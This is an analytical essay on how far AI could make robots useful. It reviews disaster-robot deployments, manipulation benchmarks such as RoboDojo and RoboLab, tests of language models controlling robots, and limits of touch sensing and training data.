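Fukushima prompted the best-known test of disaster robots. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks modelled on work in a damaged plant: drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a secret task, get across or through rubble, and climb stairs. Operators helped from a distance over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Of 23 teams, three completed all eight tasks. The South Korean team KAIST won in just under 45 minutes, on a course that a person could probably have finished in several minutes. KAIST's humanoid could kneel down and roll on wheels, which spared it much of the walking. Many of the other robots fell over, some because of operator mistakes, and few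 could get up again.

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, tested how well robots could explore and find objects, but did not require them to handle anything. Teams sent in walking, driving and flying robots to look for 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and dummies that stood in for survivors. They scored a point for each object whose position they reported to within five metres. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, and radio worked badly underground, so the robots had to explore largely by themselves. The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. The Triage Challenge, which DARPA began in 2023, also mainly tests sensing, with drones and ground vehicles that find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance.

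Robots that can cross rough ground have since become much cheaper. In *SPARC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce a rescue competition in which every team will use the same commercial robot, which has four legs with wheels on its feet. They also report how a closely related robot without wheels did at a 2026 contest for legged robots, where it had to cross lanes of gravel, rails, stepped blocks and pipes without a driver. When the lanes were level, it succeeded every time and took about three minutes for a round trip. When the organisers tilted several of the lanes for the later rounds, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, excluding the rotating ramps, and took four to five minutes. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

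These lanes are simpler than real rubble. The organisers build them from standard modules, each 2.4 by 4.8 metres, so that teams around the world can practise on the same terrain. Even so, a slope was enough to reduce the same software's perfect record to a mixed one. Robots are further behind at handling objects. The new competition has no standard arm yet, so its first rounds will probably concentrate on navigation. The contests since 2015 are good evidence that robots can now walk, map and search with little help, but they provide only weak evidence about whether a robot could open the valve once it got there.

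### How much better AI would have helped

Some of these failures were due to hardware and others to control, even though humans controlled most of the machines. The table sorts the main difficulties at the chemical plant and at Fukushima by whether a better controller, with the same hardware, would have removed them.

| Difficulty | Would a better controller have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Slow driving through a dark, cluttered building | Mostly |
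| Pipes in the wrong order | Yes, if it had checked the workers' preparations |
| Radio too weak inside the building | Partly, since a robot that acts alone needs less radio |
| Cameras that fail under radiation | Partly, since a program can move the arm without them for a while |
| Staircase too narrow for most robots | No |
| Arm too short for the valve | No, though an AI could have suggested the extension |
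| Sensors without protection against acid and water | No |
| Stuck brake on a joint | No, someone still has to change the motor |

Communications are the most important of the partial cases. Radio limited the German mission most, because it ruled out the extra sensors and stopped the indoor drone. But the operators needed a good link only because they were outside the building. An AI on board the robot could have used the laser scanner and thermal cameras without sending pictures out. It would still have needed a computer that could survive acid and water, and the plant's managers would probably have insisted on being able to stop the robot at any time. TEPCO's cameras are another partial case. In tests, operators could pull the arm back into its box with every camera dead, using only the control program and the virtual model. They still plan to replace failed cameras, because precise work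 needs them.

Disaster robots are also limited by remote control, because the operator sees through a few cameras and usually has no sense of touch. Zhou and colleagues cite observations of disaster drills in which rescuers spent a disproportionate amount of time working out the robot's state and location, and struggled to match the camera view to their own picture of the site. Some of the slowness of disaster robots therefore comes from the way people control them, and a good AI with direct access to all the sensors could avoid it. For the same reason, a robot's failure under human control is weaker evidence that its body is inadequate than it first appears.

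The operators also lacked knowledge of the site. In Germany they knew how to drive the robot, but they needed a plant employee to tell them which reactor and valve they were looking at. An AI could have had the plant's drawings and maintenance records, but the fire had changed the building, and the employee knew it by sight.

The help rescuers say they need is often closer to office work than to robotics. Zhou and colleagues held focus groups with eight police officers from five Virginia departments who had taken part in searches for missing people. The officers described four problems: dividing searchers between competing theories of where the person went, keeping everyone informed, planning routes that suit the type of person who is missing, and fatigue. They thought ground robots could reduce their reliance on paper references and mental arithmetic. Most of this help would come from software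 that plans and keeps records, while the robots would mainly supply images. The sample is small, and the officers were responding to a presentation, since departments do not yet use robot fleets in this way. Still, the study suggests that, at least in searches, AI could be useful well before robots can do the physical work.

The rows marked "No" concern reach, size, protection and spare parts. Engineers can solve all of these problems, and AI could help them work faster, but the solutions are physical objects that somebody has to make, test and bring to the site. The locksmiths in Germany solved the reach problem during preparations for the mission. At Fukushima, IRID and TEPCO took nine years to develop an arm and get it into the reactor.

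### Why disasters are an extreme sample

Anyone who expects rapid growth from robots can object that these deployments are weak evidence about ordinary work. People send robots into disasters when the site is too dangerous for humans, so the record consists almost entirely of the hardest cases. Rescue teams also have little money. The German task force had to leave its best sensors behind partly because researchers build equipment to be changed quickly and rarely seal it against acid. A company that sold thousands of robots for work in chemical plants could afford to seal them properly.

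Work at Fukushima is slow despite large funding. A better explanation than lack of money is that almost everything there is a one-off. TEPCO has a single arm, with unusual parts, for one opening in one reactor. It has good reason to be cautious, because a mistake could strand the machine or spread contamination, and there are no earlier attempts, let alone a thousand, to learn from. A factory that makes the same robot every few minutes is in the opposite position. The nine years spent on the arm are therefore a bad guide to how long a robot for building sites would take to develop.

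The sample is also biased in robots' favor. Teams tend to write up missions that went well, and in Germany they could assess the job before accepting it. When no available robot could help, there was often no mission to report. Disaster robots also get an unusual amount of human help. The German mission used researchers, emergency services, two fire brigades and a workshop to turn a valve once, which is far too much help for routine maintenance.

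Growth does not require robots to work in rubble, since the owner of a wrecked factory can often fence it off and build another elsewhere. People can also keep doing the rare, difficult jobs as long as some are willing. The evidence from disasters is more relevant to AI systems operating without any human help, because they would have to deal with every fire and leak themselves.

Even so, disasters matter somewhat to an economy that keeps its robots in orderly places, because those places can be wrecked. The German plant was a structured workplace before the fire. Its owner could not abandon the reactor afterwards, because it might have exploded, and production at the facility stopped until somebody opened the valve. How much such events would slow an automated economy depends on how often they happen, how much production stops each time, and how long it takes to get a suitable machine to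 the site.

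## What tests of robot manipulation show

Most physical work is easier than opening a valve in a burnt building. Researchers test robots on ordinary manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by contact, with tasks such as stacking bowls or capping a pen. The robots are usually arms fixed to a table in a well-lit room. Researchers can run different control policies on the same task many times, so these tests measure progress better than one-off missions do.

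### How a manipulation test works

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a careful version of the usual test procedure. Before each trial, someone resets the scene by laying a picture of the intended layout over the live camera image and moving the objects until the two match. The robot then attempts the task without help. Three evaluators independently score the recording without knowing which policy controlled the robot.

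The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. A partial score also gives credit for steps along the way, so it can be much higher. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in simulated homes. One system earned a partial score of 0.70 out of 1 for both spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom, but it finished the spraying in seven of ten runs and the tidying in only two. An employer would usually care more about the success rate, since somebody has to find and finish each incomplete job.

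Scores also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. Developers normally train a policy further on demonstrations of the tested tasks, and testers may then change the objects, lighting or room. In the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robot company X Square Robot compared four policies in simulation. The best succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones, and the second figure is the relevant one for unstructured environments.

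Researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply in simulation, but friction, contact and small motor errors are hard to reproduce. X Square Robot tuned its simulated arms until their movements matched the real ones to within millimetres, and found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores. That is high enough to make simulation useful for comparing policies, but it leaves about 30% of the variation in real scores unexplained. A policy that scores 60% in simulation may also score higher or lower than that on a real arm.

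Small numbers of trials are a bigger problem in tests on real hardware. A robot that fails ten times out of ten could have a true success rate of about 30%, and five successes in ten could mean a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Liao and colleagues note that evaluations of robot policies usually involve fewer than 15 trials per task. The chip maker NVIDIA calculates that 1,030 runs are enough to estimate a success rate near 90% to within two percentage points. An average over many tasks is therefore much more reliable than the result for any single task.

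### Ten policies and human operators on the same arms

RoboDojo, whose results date from July 2026, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The real tasks use three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X, with six different tasks for each. These tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes, plugging in a charger, taking Lego apart and packing a backpack. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on 100 demonstrations of each task, or about an hour of recordings per task. They then gave each policy ten trials at each real task, for a total of 180 real trials per policy.

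For comparison, expert teleoperators did the same tasks with the same robots. A teleoperator moves a "leader" arm of the same build as the robot's arm, which copies the movement. Each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations.

| Controller | ARX X5, success | Piper, success | Piper X, success | All tasks, success | All tasks, partial score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
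| π0.5 | 13.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 12.8% | 22.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 0% | 7.2% | 12.0 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0) | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 4.4% | 9.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 3.9% | 7.9 |
| X-VLA | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 7.6 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| π0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 5.8 |
| StarVLA-α | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.6 |
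| DM0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Expert teleoperators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100.0 |

The best policy, π0.5, released in 2025 by the American company Physical Intelligence, completed 23 of its 180 trials. With that number of trials, its true success rate on these tasks could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 18%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test three times for three of the policies, the overall success rates varied by only about one percentage point, although results for single tasks varied more.

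Almost half of π0.5's successes came from two easy tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. It never plugged in the charger, hung up the mugs or sorted the objects. It earned 28% of the available points for filling a pen holder but never completed the task. All the policies did badly on the Piper X, but that robot also had different tasks, so the table does not show whether the arm or the tasks caused the poor results.

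The human experts succeeded at every task using the same arms, so the arms are good enough, and nearly all of the shortfall must lie in how the policies turn sensor data into movement. In the German chemical plant, by contrast, the operators were skilled but the arm was too short.

The policies received pictures from three cameras, whereas people who use leader arms often sit beside the robot and can see the table directly. If the RoboDojo operators did so, the result rules out the arms and grippers as the limitation but does not fully rule out the cameras. The operators also had far more practice than an hour per task, and a lifetime of handling objects such as mugs and pens.

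Chen and colleagues tested 30 policies in simulation, with up to 150 runs per task. The best one, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded 8.8% of the time on average. Expert operators succeeded 76% of the time in the simulator, using virtual-reality controls, and every time on real arms. Some of the difficulty in simulation therefore probably comes from the simulator and its controls.

The simulated tasks also show some of the ways policies fail. The best policy succeeded 1.7% of the time on new instructions that required only familiar skills, compared with 80% for the experts. When the testers varied the background, lighting and objects and added up to 25 pieces of clutter, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's partial score fell from 22 to under 2 out of 100. The score of Spatial Forcing, a policy with better spatial training, fell from 21 to 7. Many policies also failed to detect their own mistakes. After failing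 to line up a key with a lock, they continued with the pushing movement.

### Hidden and covered objects

RoboDojo mostly tests tasks that the policies were trained on. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five openly available policies in October 2026 on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. A single simulated arm had to find and handle objects in 1,009 indoor scenes, with 500 to 1,000 different set-ups for each of eight tasks.

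The highest success rate for any policy on any task was 26.6%, for picking up an object by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle. The best success rate for picking up a target was 18% when other objects surrounded and partly hid it, and 14% when something lay on top of it. When the target was inside a container, such as a drawer, every policy failed every time.

Clutter caused many of the failures. When five or more other objects were close to the target, the success rate was less than half that on a clear surface, and the robot often reached for the wrong object. Vision-language models given recordings of the attempts had trouble telling success from failure, as they did in *LADDER*.

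In one task, taken from research on infants, two upturned mugs drop onto a surface, one of them over a ball, and the robot has to lift the mug that hides the ball. No policy succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the policies' inability to use earlier observations. But a robot that lifted a mug at random would be right half the time, so the policies must also have had trouble interpreting the task or lifting a mug at all.

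A conventional planning program solved 100% of the tasks, but it had privileged information from the simulator, and the researchers kept only scenes that it could solve. The result still shows that the arm is physically capable of the tasks. TiPToP, a system that combines a planner with a vision-language model, is a fairer comparison. It picked up partly hidden objects nearly twice as often as the best of the five policies, though it also got worse as clutter increased.

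All five policies had their final training on DROID, a collection of recordings in which hidden and covered objects are rare. Guru and colleagues therefore suspect that the policies failed because they were trained on too few suitable examples. The policies have quite different designs but failed in similar ways, which supports this explanation. If it is right, more varied recordings should help a good deal, although RoboDojo suggests that a hundred examples of each task are not enough.

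### Progress since 2024

Testers often include the same older policies, so readers can follow progress on a fixed set of tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0 dates from 2024 and π0.5 from 2025.

| Test | π0 | π0.5 | Best listed result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (simulated, 120 tasks) | 5.0% | 28.0% | 86.0% (AMP1, December) |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense (simulated, picking a partly hidden object) | 2.8% | 14.1% | 18.0% (DreamZero, October) |
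| RoboChallenge (real, 30 tasks) | 9.0% | 17.7% | 37.3% (DM0, February) |
| RoboDojo (real, 18 tasks) | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% (π0.5, July) |

Scores have risen most on NVIDIA's *RoboLab*, which tests visual, relational and procedural skills at three levels of difficulty. Around mid-2026, the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* described NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy as the new leader, with a success rate of 36.8%, just ahead of π0.5. By December 5, NVIDIA's leaderboard showed AMP1 at 86.0% and the runner-up at 57.1%. On the most complex tasks, AMP1 reached 79%, against 13.5% for π0.5. Claims from 2025 that general-purpose policies fail at most simulated pick-and-place tasks are therefore out of date.

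AMP1 and the runner-up are agentic systems, in which a language model directs the robot. The strongest system in *LADDER* worked in a similar way, and Anthropic has tested how well general language models control several robot bodies. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in RoboLab as in real-world tests, but AMP1 could still score lower on a physical arm than its 86% in RoboLab.

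Robots have also improved at household tasks in simulation. The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a success rate of 12.4% and an average partial score of 0.26, according to the contest's *Challenge Leaderboard*. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) raised the number of tasks to 100 and supplied 1,950 hours of human demonstrations. The robot has two arms on a wheeled base and must search rooms, open things, cook and clean. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the new edition kept the 50 old tasks but cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the human average.

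Results for single tasks suggest that the best systems now outperform the 2025 winner despite the shorter limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-placed entry, which made microwave popcorn in 90–100% of its validation runs and cooked hot dogs in 80–90%. Across eleven old tasks, mostly cooking, it succeeded in about a third of runs. It almost never managed to chop wood, can food or make a pizza. Results on the new tasks were just as uneven. The robot stored honey every time and unloaded a car in 60–100% of runs, but it vacuumed the floors in at most 20%.

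These gains came from several methods. Wang and colleagues' system of checks and corrections completed 37 of 100 runs across five of the 2026 tasks, while π0.5 alone completed seven. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents instead practise a task for 128 simulated episodes and improve a control program as they go. On six tasks where the 2025 entrants had made little progress, their average partial score was 46.5%, with a range of 9% to 100%. Such practice is much slower on a real robot, where somebody has to put everything back after each failure. Larger training runs also help. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reached 57.6% on the simulated kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365, up from a previous best of 46.6%.

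The trend on real hardware is harder to read. Both physical tests in the table show a clear gain from π0 to π0.5, but their results for later policies conflict. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists DM0 at 37.3%, twice the rate of π0.5, but in RoboDojo DM0 completed none of its 180 trials and moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely. RoboChallenge supplies up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, ten times as many as RoboDojo, which may explain part of the difference. The RoboDojo team also trained all ten policies itself, and a policy's own developers would probably tune it better.

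*RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and instructions instead of using fixed tasks. They run two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and record which did better. This covers far more variety than a standard layout, but it only ranks the policies, so it cannot show how often the best one succeeds or how fast that rate is rising. The method is also open to abuse, and the blog post on leaderboards reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators did not finish their assigned comparisons. The post also notes that π0.5 has held its rank well against newer models, and suggests that the reason is its developers' tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

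In these tests, progress since 2025 has been fast in simulation and slower or less certain on real arms. Part of the difference may be a delay in testing policies on real robots. Chen and colleagues tried only ten that way, and those did not include the top two from their simulated ranking.

### Closed models and companies' own tests

Companies report much higher success rates than those in the open tests. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy from the Chinese online retailer JD succeeded in 81.9% of trials across six real tasks. π0.5 reached 66.2% on the same tasks, about five times its rate in RoboDojo. The choice of tasks and the amount of preparation can evidently change a result far more than the difference between two good policies.

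Liu and colleagues also found that increasing one stage of training from 5,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings raised success from 57.6% to 81.9%, so four times the data cut failures by a little more than half. If that trend continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would take roughly two million hours, which a thousand robots recording for eight hours a day could collect in about nine months. Two measurements on six tasks are a weak basis for extrapolation, and harder tasks would need more data. But the calculation suggests that if a shortage of recordings is the main obstacle, a large company could overcome it fairly quickly.

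Some of the strongest models are missing from the open tests. Generalist reported in April that GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99% on selected tasks, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). Physical Intelligence has followed π0.5 with π0.7, which can control a new kind of robot without extra training, according to Liu and colleagues. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's latest model on November 10 as its most capable yet, with better dexterity and reliability. None of the three is in the RoboDojo or MolmoSpaces-CommonSense results or on the RoboLab leaderboard, so the open results are best read as a lower limit on what the leading companies can do.

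A company can choose tasks that suit its model and collect as many demonstrations as it needs. Its reported success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. But a factory would prepare a robot for a particular job in the same way, so for economic growth, a 99% success rate on a few valuable tasks could matter more than 13% on eighteen assorted ones.

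Narrow skills can also work in unfamiliar places. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues trained separate policies for picking up objects, opening things and closing them, then tested the policies in new surroundings with new objects. Each policy receives the coordinates of the point to touch, so another program or a person has to interpret the instruction first. The policy for picking up objects succeeded on the first try 83% of the time, far more often than π0.5, and 90% of the time with retries. If attempts were independent, a single retry would have raised the rate to 97%, so some objects or positions were evidently much harder than others. Retries raised the success rate from 81% to 91% for opening and from 96% to 98% for closing.

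### What tabletop tests leave out

Compared with most workplaces, the RoboDojo table is a structured environment. The arms, cameras and lights stay in fixed positions, the objects are familiar and no one walks past. A policy that succeeds 13% of the time there would probably do worse on a building site, where it would also have to find the work and get to it. The human result shows that these arms can cap a pen or pack a bag, but not whether they could lift a sack of cement or loosen a rusted bolt.

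Chen and colleagues plan to add tests of walking humanoids, many-fingered hands and touch sensors. BEHAVIOR already requires the robot to move between rooms, but only in simulation, where motors do not overheat and gears do not wear. Success rates also give little information about safety. Several RoboDojo policies shook or repeated useless movements, and some made dangerous ones. On a real arm, such movements can break the equipment or hurt someone, while in a simulator they only lower the score.

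The largest omission in these tests is long periods of continuous work. The 180 trials of π0.5 took 202 minutes, including resets, or just over a minute each. Someone put the objects back after every attempt, so errors never carried over into the next task. In a real job, the robot would have to deal with whatever it had dropped or knocked over. At that pace, even a robot that failed at only one task in a hundred would fail about four times in an eight-hour shift.

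## Whether more intelligence would be enough

In the RoboDojo tests, skilled people completed every task using the same robot arms with which the best policy failed seven times in eight. Some forecasters conclude from such results that robot bodies are already mostly adequate, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use them at once. This argument combines two of the four premises: that AI good at cognitive work can also control a body, and that adequate bodies exist or could be built quickly.

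### The teleoperation argument

The reasoning has four steps.

1. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours.
2. The robot's body is good enough for whatever they can then do with it.
3. A superhuman AI would learn to control the robot at least as fast as a person.
4. So once such an AI exists, robots become as useful as teleoperated ones almost immediately, without years of research on robot learning.

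The reader who made this argument under the essay in Inference Magazine added that teleoperated machines seem more capable and cheaper than the rest of the robot industry would suggest. The reader, who admitted to being no expert, remembered a video, probably ten or more years old, of one cleaning a messy house. The conclusion is close to true by definition in both this argument and Binder's, because both define advanced AI as already able to operate a robot. The uncertainty is then about when such an AI will arrive, rather than about robots. An AI could prove theorems and write most of the world's software for years before it met either definition.

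In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra leaned towards the view that humanoid robots are not very useful today because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies, as with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make the thousands of existing humanoids useful, and the next question would be how many more are needed. But the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because human drivers had shown for a century that a car's body is good enough for driving. People have no similar record of doing ordinary jobs by remotely controlling humanoids.

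How fast people learn also depends on the job. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), three people drove a small wheeled robot without being told the tasks or the building's layout in advance, and completed 95% of the tasks. Fine handling takes longer to learn. RoboDojo's operators were highly practised, so their perfect score is no evidence that a newcomer could do the same after an afternoon. An AI might need just as much practice, but it could practise on many robots at once and copy the skill to all of them.

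### What a remote operator lacks

Some of an operator's handicaps would not affect an AI. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of them. Operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little more than open and close the fingers. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that they can place things to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. That guess is too pessimistic for skilled people with good controls, since RoboDojo's operators plugged in chargers, which takes much finer placement.

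A person operating a robot hand may be unable to feel what it touches, either because the hand has no touch sensors or because the controls do not relay the sensors' readings. An AI operating the hand would also lack touch in the first case, but in the second it could use the readings directly.

An AI on board the robot would avoid the delays that come from the network and from human reactions, but today's large models add a delay of their own. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling a legged robot directly in real time takes about 83 commands a second, whereas the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They had to pause the simulation while they waited for the model. Slow responses matter much less for an arm fixed to a table, because it does not fall over while it waits.

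### Tests of general-purpose models on robots

Researchers can test whether general AI progress carries over to robots by having a language model control one. For its Butter-Bench test, the company Andon Labs chose a robot with wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so that the tasks would not depend on dexterity. The model picks simple commands, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo or going to a point on a map. Five tasks require it to find packages near the door, work out which bag contains butter, detect that the customer has moved, wait for the customer to take the butter, and plan a long route in stages. A sixth combines these into one delivery.

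Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 30 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 12 runs (40%). A version of Gemini with special training in physical reasoning completed eight (27%), but 30 runs per model are too few to rank the two reliably. No model ever detected that the customer was missing. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better view of a bag, became disoriented and gave up. People did nearly everything with the same commands, so the failures were due to the 2025 models rather than the robot.

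Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much AI helps people with an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and gave them a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long, mainly because it connected to the robot's sensors much faster. With only two teams, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The employees without Claude may also have been unusually slow, since they were used to working with it every day.

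*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked with a robot alone. Claude Opus 4.1 had earlier been unable even to connect to the robot on its own. Opus 4.7 finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the human team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress. However, these were mostly programming tasks involving a robot. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but could not nudge the ball back. The human volunteers had done this with a hand controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

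A test with a flying drone had a similar result. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, 15 models had to map an office from video, locate the drone on the map, fly between rooms, and detect and follow a person. At its best, Claude Fable 5 matched a program written by people with AI help on every part except the mapping. On the real drone, its poor map was enough to make the flight fail, and the drone flew into a wall that the model had mistaken for a doorway.

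Berman and colleagues found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. When models directly commanded a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. The researchers also gave the models a cursor that could be moved over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at any point and measure its distance. On a subset of the tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects hardly helped. Evidently, the model could move the arm well enough for many tasks but could not locate objects precisely without the cursor.

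### Results since GPT-6 Astra

Until recently, engineers had to choose between general models with a poor grasp of space and specialised policies that did poorly outside their training (*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, 2026). This changed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with good results after five iterations. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that it beat existing methods by wide margins, and that the usual step limits make it look weaker than it is.

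By late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every model built for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). General progress explains part of this, since coding and robot skills had a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 language models. But the newest leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. General intelligence scores do not explain the gap either. Playground believes that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this.

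If Playground is right, a smarter AI is not automatically good at operating robots, but the extra training it needs works quickly. AIs made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and then the leading AI's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months.

These models are still slow and expensive. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's data, the best one succeeds one time in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Most of that money goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt costs about a tenth as much. A person earning $30 an hour could work for almost four hours for the same $115. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. The three months since September are a short period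 to extrapolate from, so the range between those two figures is a fairer forecast than either.

Many of the remaining failures involve contact. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands after five practice runs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 runs, including every attempt to play a tune on a toy piano and to fit a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack and no laundry into a washing machine.

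*VICTR* (2026) drew the same distinction after a small trial on a real two-armed robot. Astra reasoned and planned well, but policies built for the robot carried out the movements better. According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised policies in simulation at following instructions and understanding space, but trailed one of those policies at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. Some of these failures are easy to fix. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly when the testers told it to hold the handles.

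Text-only tests can overstate how well a model will do when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real-world failure rates would be lower.

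### The shortage of robot data

Training data is scarcest for physical contact between robots and objects. Developers can use a lot of what models learn from text and images. In July 2023, for example, Google trained a language model to output robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). But text and images give a robot only some idea of what an egg is, and little information about how hard it can squeeze one without breaking it.

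The most direct way to get more training data is to record more robots at work. These recordings match the robot being trained, but each hour of recording takes an hour of robot time and often an hour of human labour. Google ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, but later closed it. Better training methods can get more out of each recording, and AI could help invent them, though somebody would still have to test them on real robots.

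Video of people working is plentiful. Tesla has employees wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Brooks objects that video leaves out the forces that a hand feels and applies. A group at MIT instead attaches a robot hand about ten centimetres from a person's own. The robot fingers copy the movements of the person's fingers and record what they touch, while the person feels some resistance at the joints. This captures better data but loses video's main advantage, its abundance, because somebody has to wear the device for every recording.

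Simulation is cheaper than either, but it is worst at reproducing physical contact. Google DeepMind's Genie 2 could turn a picture into a three-dimensional world that stayed consistent for up to a minute. Inference Magazine expects models like this to help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine movements.

The newest general models may need far fewer examples to learn a task. Huxiu reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of a person doing a new task, and that the model copied it with a robot arm on the first attempt. A single success doesn't show how often the method works. But if this works widely, robots will no longer need hundreds of demonstrations to learn what to do, and the main shortage will be data on how objects feel and respond.

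### Hands, touch and strength

Brooks thinks this shortage will last because nobody yet knows how to record touch properly. He argues that speech recognition succeeded partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, whereas there is no comparable way to capture and replay touch. A human fingertip has around 1,000 touch receptors, roughly ten times as many as the entire 94-sensor robot hand that Inference Magazine cites. Some human receptors also detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which helps people use tools precisely.

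His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from a laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights the match, so the videos are better evidence that poor touch slows work than that it makes work impossible. At a quarter of human speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 24 weeks instead of six. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and arm, and fumbling is more serious with a syringe than with a match.

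Other sensors might make up for some of the missing touch. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, relayed the argument that self-driving cars lack human eyes but have laser scanners and radar, and that a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared. Brooks's former company built a gripper with a camera that shows the object it is about to grasp. RoboDojo's operators also did well with simple grippers. But a camera cannot see a bolt behind a pipe, and repairers often have to work by feel.

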